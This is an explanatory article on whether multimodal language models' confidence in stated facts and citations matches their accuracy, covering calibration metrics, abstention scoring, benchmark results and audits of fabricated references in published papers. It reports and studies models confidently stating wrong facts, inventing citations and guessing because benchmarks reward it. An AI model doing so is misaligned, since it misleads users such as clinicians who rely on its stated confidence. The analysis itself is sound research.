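# Calibrated Confidence in the Facts and Citations Stated by Multimodal Language Models

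## What does it mean for a confident claim to be calibrated?

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text, and sometimes audio or video, and produces text in reply. Its replies often contain specific facts, such as a date, a dose or the title of a paper, and the wrong ones can read as fluently as the right ones. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. Calibration is an older idea than language models, and much of its mathematics comes from weather forecasting.

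Suppose a doctor uploads a scanned hospital report and asks what dose of a blood thinner the patient takes, and whether it suits her. The model answers that the report gives 2.5 mg twice a day, that this is the recommended dose for someone with her kidney function, and that a 2019 trial supports it. It gives the trial's authors, title and journal. The answer reads as one statement, but it contains at least four claims, a claim being something that one can check as true or false by itself:

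1. The scan shows 2.5 mg. The model may have misplaced a decimal point, or read the line for another drug.
2. Guidelines recommend 2.5 mg for such a patient. The model may have read the page correctly and still be wrong about the medicine.
3. The 2019 trial exists, with those authors, that title and that journal.
4. The trial supports the dose. A real paper may concern different patients, or may have found the opposite.

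Anyone with the scan can check whether the dose was read correctly. Checking the recommendation requires a current guideline, and confirming that the trial exists requires a bibliographic database. To check whether the trial supports the dose, a person has to read the paper. A single confidence figure for the whole answer would hide the differences between these four claims. If each claim had a 90% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, all four would be right only 66% of the time. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* also argues that each claim in a long medical answer needs to be checked separately and traced to a source.

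### Where a model's confidence can be found

In a common design, an image encoder cuts the scan into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts those lists into the same form the language model uses for tokens, the short pieces of text it works with. The model then processes the image and question as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The finished text doesn't show whether "2.5" came from the scan or from what usually appears in writing about the drug.

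Those token probabilities are one place to look for confidence. The probability of an entire answer is a product:

P(answer | input) = P(token 1 | input) × P(token 2 | input, token 1) × …

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers get low figures. Ten tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.35, and evaluators often take the tenth root to get back to 0.9. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this probability is the only confidence signal a model produces by construction, since every other one needs a prompt or an interpretation. However, it measures how likely the model was to write those exact words, so two correct phrasings of one fact split the probability between them.

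Measuring confidence by how often repeated samples agree avoids relying on the wording of any one answer. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the evaluator groups the answers by meaning. If eight of the ten give 2.5 mg, the confidence in that answer is 0.8. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this scale is coarse. Ten samples allow only steps of 0.1, and each extra sample requires another run of the model.

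The model can also state its confidence, either as a number ("90% sure") or through wording such as "the report clearly shows", "this appears to be" or "I cannot read the figure". Stated confidence is the only kind the doctor sees, because she has no access to token probabilities and will not ask the same question ten times to compare the answers.

These signals can differ for the same claim. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence once as a number from 0 to 100 and once as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two was 0.13, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. The largest model has 7 billion parameters and the questions were text only, so the figure may not carry over to frontier systems.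 It is still a good reason to check which signal and prompt the researchers used for any calibration result.

### Calibration, and what an average leaves out

As a formula, which *CALIBER* (2026) gives in nearly this form, a confidence signal is calibrated if, for every value p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Calibration describes a set of claims rather than any single one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that assigns 70% confidence to every claim and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which claims are wrong.

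The usual measure of departure from the formula is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts claims into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the claims:

ECE = Σ (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Take 1,000 claims. The model states 600 of them at 99% confidence, and 570 of those are right. It states the other 400 at 60%, and 240 are right. The 60% group is exactly calibrated. The 99% group has an accuracy of 95%, a gap of 0.04. So

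ECE = 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.024

which looks excellent. But 99% confidence on 600 claims promises 6 errors, and there are 30. A reader who double-checks the 60% claims and acts on the 99% ones will meet five times as many errors as the model led her to expect, all of them in the group she had no reason to check. It could be worse than that. If 500 of the 600 were easy readings of printed names, all correct, and the other 100 were citations, then the citations would be right 70% of the time at a stated 99%, and the ECE would still be 0.024. An average can hide the errors that matter most.

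ECE also depends on the number of bins. Using the same signal and answers for one set of 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues computed an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right claim as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. If a claim has a true probability q of being right and the model reports p, the expected score is

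q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the reported probability, and the first is zero only when p = q. Reporting one's true probability therefore gives the best expected score, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. But it, too, barely reflects the overconfidence in the example, because the first term squares the gap between the stated and true probabilities. Stating 99% when the true probability is 95% adds only 0.04², or 0.0016, per claim. If the model had stated 95% on those 600 claims, its Brier score would have improved only from 0.1255 to 0.1245.

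Neither measure isolates discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right claims from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. If you draw one right and one wrong claim at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence, AUROC is the probability that you win, with ties counting as half a win. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so replacing 99% with 95% in the example doesn't change it.

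A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The three models in the table make the same 1,000 claims, of which 810 are right, and differ only in the confidence they attach to them.

| Confidence attached | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on 600 claims (570 right), 60% on 400 (240 right) | 0.024 | 0.77 | 0.125 |
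| 81% on every claim | 0 | 0.50 | 0.154 |
| 60% on all 810 right claims, 50% on all 190 wrong ones | 0.419 | 1.00 | 0.177 |

The model that always gives 81% has perfect calibration but no discrimination. The model that gives 60% to right claims and 50% to wrong ones separates them perfectly, yet it has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score. Another model has the best Brier score, although it is not the best on either calibration or discrimination.

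Something close to this happens with real models. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had about half the ECE of agreement between samples (0.033 against 0.068). It achieved this by staying near the overall accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, stated confidence never rose above 0.50 once calibrated. Agreement between samples had twice the resolution (the part of the Brier score that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

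Researchers disagree about whether it matters more that confidence ranks right claims above wrong ones or that its values are accurate. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* reports only AUROC, which measures ranking, on the ground that a signal that ranks well should not be penalized for being on the wrong scale, as stated confidence often is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment because it doesn't show whether the numbers are meaningful. Which matters more depends largely on who uses the number. A hospital that has checked a few hundred of a model's answers can learn that claims stated at 99% are right 95% of the time and rescale, but rescaling cannot separate right claims from wrong ones with the same confidence. A doctor reading a single answer has no data for rescaling, so she needs the stated number to be accurate.

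All of these measures need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each claim. Most benchmarks already supply both, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine recent technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

### When answering pays

A calibrated probability still leaves open what to do with it. The model can answer, or it can abstain, which means declining to answer or admitting that it does not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that ties the choice to a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's probability of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

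p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t.

At t = 0.5 the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, at t = 0.9 it is 9, and at t = 0.99 it is 99. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) At t = 0 a wrong answer carries no penalty, as in most benchmarks, so guessing is always a better strategy than admitting ignorance. The threshold can also be derived from the harm a wrong answer would do. If a wrong dose is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 99%.

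The rule is only as reliable as the probability it uses. If t is 0.98, each error loses 49 points. For the 600 claims stated at 99%, the model should therefore answer them all and expect 594 − 6 × 49 = 300 points. It actually scores 570 − 30 × 49 = −900, so it would have done better to abstain. When the penalty for errors is this large, an overconfidence of four percentage points, which appeared as 0.024 in the ECE, is enough to turn an expected gain into a large loss.

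Models do not reliably follow the rule, even when it is applied to their own stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues also let their models either answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, a loss of 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass, so a model should answer when its confidence is above two thirds. The models had stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases and should have answered in all of these, but they passed in 27% of them. Either the stated confidence or the choice does not reflect the model's real chance of being right, and quite possibly neither does.

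A threshold affects a system's coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the share of its answers that are wrong. If the model in the example answers everything, coverage is 100% and risk is 19%. With a threshold of 90%, it makes only the 600 claims stated with 99% confidence. Coverage falls to 60% and risk to 5%, but the model also withholds 240 right answers.

Low risk by itself is weak evidence of good judgment, because a system can lower its risk by answering fewer questions. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model abstains on the right questions by requiring a best guess after each abstention. On PopQA, a set of questions heavy in little-known facts, GPT-5 mini with no special instruction answered 97% of questions and got 53% of its answers wrong. When told to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% and got 22% of those answers wrong.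 Its guesses on the rest showed that abstaining had withheld 88% of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, given the same instruction, answered only 0.2% of the questions.

Low confidence also has different causes that call for different remedies. If the decimal point on the scan is smudged, the uncertainty comes from the input, and the model should abstain or request a better scan. If the page is clear but the model cannot reliably recall the guideline, looking it up would help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the standard calibration measures do not distinguish between these causes.

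### Three ways a citation can be wrong

The trial cited in the doctor's answer might not exist, the answer might give the wrong authors or year, or the trial might be exactly as described but not support the dose. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) separates these three errors, which are often all called "hallucination".

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist, but it seldom looks odd. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes how models combine the surnames of researchers in the right field who never published together, a respected journal, a title that nearly paraphrases a real one, and sometimes a well-formed but invalid DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication). Each part looks right, so checking the format does not reveal the fabrication.

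A citation with corrupted details points to a real work but gets something about it wrong. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found errors in 36% of the DOIs of journal articles and 15% of the author lists in GPT-4o's citations to real papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined references in published computing education papers and found 17 that joined a real title to false details, and each of them had at least some invented authors. Author errors were probably more common there because those 17 were what remained after a search for suspicious references. Many of the other references flagged in that search contained ordinary human mistakes or reflected faults in the publisher's own database, so a wrong detail does not prove that a model wrote the reference.

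The line between a fabricated reference and a corrupted one is partly a convention. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* counts a reference as real if enough of it is right to identify one study. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, labels any citation with errors in two or more fields as hallucinated. A reference with a real title but the wrong authors and year could therefore count as real but flawed under the first definition and as fabricated under the second, so fabrication rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

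An unsupported citation refers to a real work that does not say what the model cites it for. Checking a database cannot catch this error, because the database only confirms that the work exists. *When fluency outpaces provenance* cites an evaluation called SourceCheckup, which found that valid links did not guarantee support for the medical statements attached to them, even when the model had retrieved the sources itself. Counts of citation errors can omit unsupported citations too. For three 2026 chatbots with web search, *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* reports that 232 of the 7,676 citations matched to real studies had corrupted details and another 23 citations matched nothing, but it does not report how many were unsupported.

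Calibration for citations depends on what the grader counts as correct. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to each of 100 citations, and 95 of the works exist but only 70 support the claims they are cited for. The model's confidence is calibrated if it refers to whether the work exists, but 25 points too high if it refers to whether the work supports the claim. A doctor using a citation to decide on a dose needs the work to support the claim.

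## How often are confident facts and citations wrong?

A model's error rate depends heavily on the questions and on whether it may decline to answer. On hard factual questions answered from memory, two of the leading models of late 2026 get about 7% and 24% of their answers wrong. When researchers asked models from 2024 and 2025 for academic references, the share that matched no real work ranged from about 10% to 95%. In most archives, well under 1% of the references in published papers are fabricated, but the number of fabricated references has grown quickly since 2024.

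### Facts answered from memory

In a closed-book test, a model answers short factual questions without documents or search. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. For one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong.

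OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources. The researchers then tested models from many laboratories on them and used the results to keep the set difficult. The error rates therefore apply to questions that only an expert would be expected to answer, and everyday questions should produce fewer errors. All the questions are in English text, so the test does not measure the additional errors that images cause.

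The prompt tells the model to give only the answer, or to make clear that it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A wrong answer is therefore a confident error, since the model could have declined but stated a false fact without a warning. The prompt doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than admitting ignorance, so each model has to apply its own confidence threshold, and some of the difference between models comes from those thresholds.

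Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Three measures follow:

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with the threshold at 50%. A model that declined every question would score 0. That would have placed it fourth of 36 models at the launch in November 2025, because only three scored above zero.

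The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures in which it stated something false instead of declining or answering in part. Its denominator leaves out every correct answer. Someone reading an answer wants to know how often the model's answers are wrong, which is i ÷ (c + i) if one sets partial answers aside. The two rates can differ widely, as the last two columns of this table show. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published results, and rounding makes them approximate.

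| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original test, November 2025* | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | −10* | 81% | 56%* |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | −6* | 26% | 58%* |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 4.8 | 49%* | 46%* |
| *Version 1.1, November 2026* | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 46 | 69%* | 24%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59%* | 54 | 11% | 7%* |

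A model's hallucination rate is how often it gives a false answer, rather than declining, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. GPT-5's rate was three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, yet slightly more than half of each model's answers were wrong. Haiku declined far more often but also had far fewer correct answers, so errors made up a similar share of the few answers it gave. Claude Fable 5.1 has a hallucination rate near 69%, but three quarters of its answers are right because it fails on only 32% of questions.

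The newer figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revision by Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company that runs the test. On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, and a fourth model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The chance that an answer from Argon is wrong also depends on its accuracy, which can be at most about 49% because Argon is not among the top three on net score. A 4% hallucination rate would mean that 4% of its answers are wrong if its accuracy were 48%, and 14% if its accuracy were 20%.

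The best net score rose from 4.8 to 54 in a year. The two versions of the test use different questions, so the difference doesn't measure progress exactly. But version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original, so an easier test can't explain the rise. Claims about factual error based on models from 2025 probably overstate the problem for the best current ones.

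An overall score can also hide large differences between subjects. In the original results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models recalled more facts but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

### When a model declines too often

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 25 models released up to the summer of 2025 declined to answer, and how reliable their answers were otherwise. It drew people, businesses, paintings and other subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked for an overview of about 200 words that included three specified facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, his place of birth and his children. An automatic check first compared the response with the subject's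 Wikipedia description to see whether it described the right subject. A second check looked for the three facts.

Three models declined about half the questions or more: GPT-5 mini (50%), Claude Sonnet 4 (49%) and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI (56%). They were not equally reliable when they did answer. Only 8% of GPT-5 mini's answers failed the first check, compared with 50% of gpt-oss-20b's. The full GPT-5 also had 8% of its answers fail, but it declined only 10% of questions. GPT-5 mini's caution was therefore somewhat useful to readers, though a model with more knowledge was just as reliable and answered far more questions. Despite gpt-oss-20b's caution, about half of the answers it gave were about something else.

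The benchmark's main score does not show this. It gives one point out of three for declining and adjusts for difficulty, and GPT-5 mini scores 50% and GPT-4.1 mini 48%. A user would still find the two models very different to work with, because GPT-4.1 mini declined almost nothing and 22% of its answers failed the first check.

Among the larger proprietary models, about 40% of the answers that passed the first check still had one of the three facts wrong or missing. Robertson and colleagues count an omitted fact as an error, so this figure includes omissions as well as false statements. The automatic checks also make mistakes. The first agreed with human judges 79% of the time and the second 88%.

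### References written on request

The usual way to test citations is to ask a model for papers on a topic and look each one up. Results vary widely. Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, according to Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a later study of GPT-4o, found a fabrication rate of 6% for papers on major depression and 28 to 29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

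Naser ran a much larger experiment on ten small and mid-sized models from six developers, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, without search access. The prompts covered 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. In some prompts, Naser asked for the most influential papers on a topic, and in others for recent advances. Both kinds included the instruction "Only cite papers you are confident exist" and then required at least eight papers. These instructions conflict when a model can confidently cite fewer than eight. In a further set of prompts, Naser supplied a list of candidate papers and asked the model to choose five.

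The experiment produced 69,557 citations. Software searched for each one in three bibliographic databases and gave the best match a score out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. A citation counted as hallucinated if it scored below 80 in all three databases. Hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These rates depend heavily on the cut-off. To test the software, Naser had a different model search the web for 75 citations that had scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. Counting that whole band as real narrows the range to 9.3% to 23.8% and lowers the rate for all ten models together from 42% to 17%. More than half of the "hallucinated" citations were therefore probably real papers with some detail wrong or missing. The check also found 8 real papers among 75 citations that had scored below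 65.

In another way, though, the overall rates are too low for someone who asks a model to recall papers from memory. With the strict cut-off, 55% of citations were hallucinated when the prompt asked for influential papers, and 74% when it asked for recent ones. Both figures are higher than the overall 42%, so the overall rate almost certainly includes the prompts that supplied a list, where a model had little occasion to invent anything. The true rate for free recall is hard to work out from the published figures, but it is probably above 17%, the overall rate with the looser cut-off, and below the strict cut-off's 55% and 74%.

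Naser also tested a control prompt that told models not to cite papers, and the 3,030 responses contained no citations. Naser concludes that models fabricate citations only when someone asks for them, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction. It doesn't show what they do when a user simply asks a question.

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 40 fields of computer science and found that half of the 331,809 references they gave were invalid. The rates ranged from 14% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 95% for a small Hunyuan model from Tencent, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%. Each prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed format, so a model could not give fewer without breaking the instructions. The software checked only titles and accepted any that were at least 90% similar to the title of a real work, so a reference with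 a real title and invented authors would pass. A manual check of 400 references marked invalid confirmed 392 of them.

The rate varied as much by field as by model. Averaged over all 13 models, it was 29% in computational linguistics and 80% in the study of digital libraries. Grok 4 Fast had a rate of 100% in artificial intelligence, mostly because it combined pieces of the example papers in its prompt.

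Both experiments included DeepSeek V3.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In Naser's data, with the looser cut-off, DeepSeek's fabrication rate was 14% and Maverick's was 12%. In *GhostCite*, DeepSeek's rate was again 14%, but Maverick's was 46%. A model's fabrication rate on one task can therefore be a poor estimate of its rate on another. Newer versions are not always better. With the stricter cut-off, the rate fell from 45% for GPT-4o mini to 11% for GPT-5 mini, but rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With the looser cut-off, the rates moved in the same directions but by less.

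### Fabricated references in published papers

Court filings and government reports have also contained invented sources, but databases let researchers check a large part of the scientific literature for them. The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

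The audit estimates the total number of fake references without judging each one individually. The researchers searched for each title in two large databases, removed entries that were not academic works, and looked for the rest on Google Scholar. Some titles remain unmatched because of typing errors, obscure journals or faulty text extraction. The unmatched share was roughly constant before 2023, so the researchers treated it as the normal level of such errors and attribute the excess since then to language models. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which holds mainly social science and law papers.

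This gives an estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. The data stop in August, so the figure assumes that the trend continued to the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined a random tenth of the papers. They reasonably consider the estimate conservative, because a real title with false details counts as a match, as does an invented title that several papers have already cited. The main risk of overestimation comes from assuming that ordinary errors stayed at their old level. Fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references, which supports the attribution to language models but cannot prove it for each case.

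Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used a different method to audit references in biomedical papers and published the results as a letter in *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they took references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each paper it lists, and checked whether the number belonged to the paper the reference described. If it didn't, they searched for the described paper in four databases. They counted the reference as fabricated if the paper was in none of them, and as an ordinary mistake if they found the paper under another number.

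Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The rate was one paper in 458 for 2025, and one in 277 for papers from early 2026 (the first seven weeks). Most affected papers had only one or two, but in a 2025 article on a urological operation, 60% of the 30 references that the researchers could check were fabricated, and these listed real urologists as authors.

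About 91% of the references that the audit's system flagged as fabricated were fabricated. The number it missed is unknown, as Practical Neurology notes, and could be large. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the researchers excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, and one would expect most fabricated references to be in that group. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier.

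The two audits give very different rates. CIDRAP reports 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, or 0.013% of references, given about 39 verified references per paper. Zhao and colleagues put the excess in PubMed Central at 0.27% in August 2025, about 20 times as high. The two samples are not identical, but a gap this large must come largely from the methods. Both audits show a steep rise since 2023, which is much better established than either level. The cause of the rise is less certain in the *Lancet* data, because companies that sell fraudulent papers may account for some of it.

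Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three major conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers in which at least one cited title had no close match. The researchers then searched for those works by hand and found that only 295 of the flagged papers (10%) contained a hallucinated reference. Most of the other flags came from faulty text extraction and similar noise, so a count based on title matching alone would have been ten times as high.

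Of the 295 papers, 20 appeared in 2024 and 275 in 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the last of the conferences, 3.7% of papers were affected. The researchers call the total a lower bound because they checked only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv. But they also counted a reference as hallucinated if a similar paper existed and two or more details, such as the authors and the venue, were wrong, so the total may include some human mistakes.

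In *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues confirmed at least one invalid reference in 1.61% of 2025 papers at eight conferences on machine learning and computer security. The average for 2020 to 2024 was 0.89%, which gives a rough idea of how common such mistakes were before ChatGPT, although only part of that period preceded its release. Some of the errors were copies, with 16 papers containing the same faulty reference to one well-known work.

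None of these rates shows how often models fabricate. A fabricated reference reaches print only if an author takes it from a model and nobody removes it, so

published rate = share of references taken from models × models' fabrication rate × share of fabrications that nobody removes

If nobody removed any fabricated references, arXiv's rate of about 0.4% could mean that authors took 1% of their references from models that fabricate 40% of the time, or 10% from models that fabricate 4% of the time. The audits measure only the combined effect of how many references come from models, how often the models fabricate them, and how many fabrications are removed. When Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85% of the unmatched references were still there, but this doesn't account for references that authors discard while writing. Some rates also count affected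 papers instead of references. An EMNLP 2025 paper has about 43 references, so if each affected paper had just one hallucinated reference, 3.7% of papers would correspond to less than 0.1% of references.

### Search, support and the most confident claims

Many people now use chatbots that search the web, but most of the experiments above switched search off, and the evidence on its effect is contradictory. *GhostCite* tested models with and without search and found no consistent effect on fabrication. The setting that turned on search also turned on step-by-step reasoning, however, so the effect of search alone is not clear. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, only 0.3% of citations from the three chatbots with web search matched no real study. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because models in *GhostCite* had to fill a quota of references. Models with access to search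 also don't always use it. A better test would give the same requests to the same models and record which citations came from pages the model had retrieved.

The lack of data on unsupported citations is a larger gap, because every audit above tested only whether the cited work exists. Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported citations more common than invented ones and harder to detect, but they don't estimate how many there are.

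There is also little evidence about the claims a model is most certain of. *AA-Omniscience* records whether a model answered, not how sure it was. The 7% of wrong answers from Gemini 4 Carbon could all be answers the model was unsure of, in which case a reader who saw its confidence could avoid most of them. They could also be spread evenly across confidence levels, and then confidence would not help. The reference experiments did not record a confidence for each citation either. To find out, an evaluator needs a stated confidence for every claim and many claims near the top of the scale. Among 100 claims stated at 99%, a calibrated model makes one error on average and a model that is right 95% of the time makes five, a difference that chance can easily hide. With 300 claims, the expected numbers are 3 and 15, which are hard to confuse.

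## Why do models state wrong details with confidence?

Language models learn from text in which people mostly state dates, doses and references without hedging. That text contains millions of examples of this style, but it may contain a particular fact only once or not at all. Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", yet most benchmarks give that reply the same score as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher on average if it guesses. Citations are especially prone to error because their format is easy to learn and most of their details are arbitrary.

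### The statistical argument

Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They prove that even if this text contains no errors, the resulting base model will produce some, under conditions that pretraining normally meets.

The proof compares writing statements with judging whether they are valid. Take all the plausible statements of some kind, and let V be the number of valid ones and E the number of errors. Half the items on a test are valid statements, chosen as often as they occur in real text, and the other half are errors chosen at random. To use a base model as the judge, one looks up the probability it gives each statement and accepts the statement if that probability is above 1/E. The model's own writing then obeys

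error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

where δ measures miscalibration.

Suppose δ is zero and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model writes. Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that make up 20% of real text. In a calibrated model, statements at or below the 1/E cut-off also make up 20% of the output. Valid statements in this group account for at most V/E of the model's total output, since each has a probability of 1/E or less, and the rest of the group must be errors. The model's error rate is therefore at least 30% minus V/E. The judge's error rate on the whole test is 15%, and doubling it gives the same 30%.

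Calibration here means only that equal shares of the model's output and of real text lie above the cut-off, which is narrower than a match between confidence and accuracy. The difference between those shares is δ. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the shares differed, multiplying all the probabilities above the cut-off by a single factor would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally make that adjustment.

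### Birthdays, and facts seen only once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't infer a birthday from a name, so if its training data doesn't include someone's birthday, it has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date correctly.

We can estimate from the training data how often a model will be asked for a birthday it has never seen. Suppose the data contain a billion statements of birthdays, and 200 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data never give that birthday. A new question from the same source is much like the removed statement, so about 20% of questions will ask for a birthday the model has never seen. This method is called Good–Turing estimation, after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

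The number of facts that appear only once in a model's training data matters because it indicates how many questions will concern facts that never appear there. The argument does not claim that the model gets the facts that appear once wrong, and it may have memorized all 200 million of them.

If the model answers every question, and is right about every birthday it has seen, its error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.95%. The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues prove is slightly weaker:

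error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once and whose answer isn't "I don't know", E is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.2, E = 364, N = 1 billion and δ = 0, the bound is 18.9%. With a million examples it is 7.7%, and with 10,000 it is negative, so it doesn't rule out a model that makes no errors. The popular version of the result, that a base model errs on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% appeared once, is an approximation for very large amounts of data. It also assumes that users ask about the same people as the training text does. If they ask about more obscure people, the error rate will be higher.

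A model can state a wrong birthday in confident wording even when it spreads its probability over many dates. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The differing answers show that the model was uncertain, but a user who asked only once would not see this.

Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, although counting follows a rule and needs no rare fact. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. Models also repeat false statements from their training text, a cause the proof excludes by assuming that the text is correct.

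### Why tests reward a guess

A developer can train a base model further so that it admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Take a question on which the model has a 10% chance of being right. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing has an expected score of 0.1 and "I don't know" scores 0. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses gains 100 points and makes 900 false statements. A penalty for wrong answers reverses the incentive:

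| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score of a guess with a 10% chance | Score of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 | 0 |

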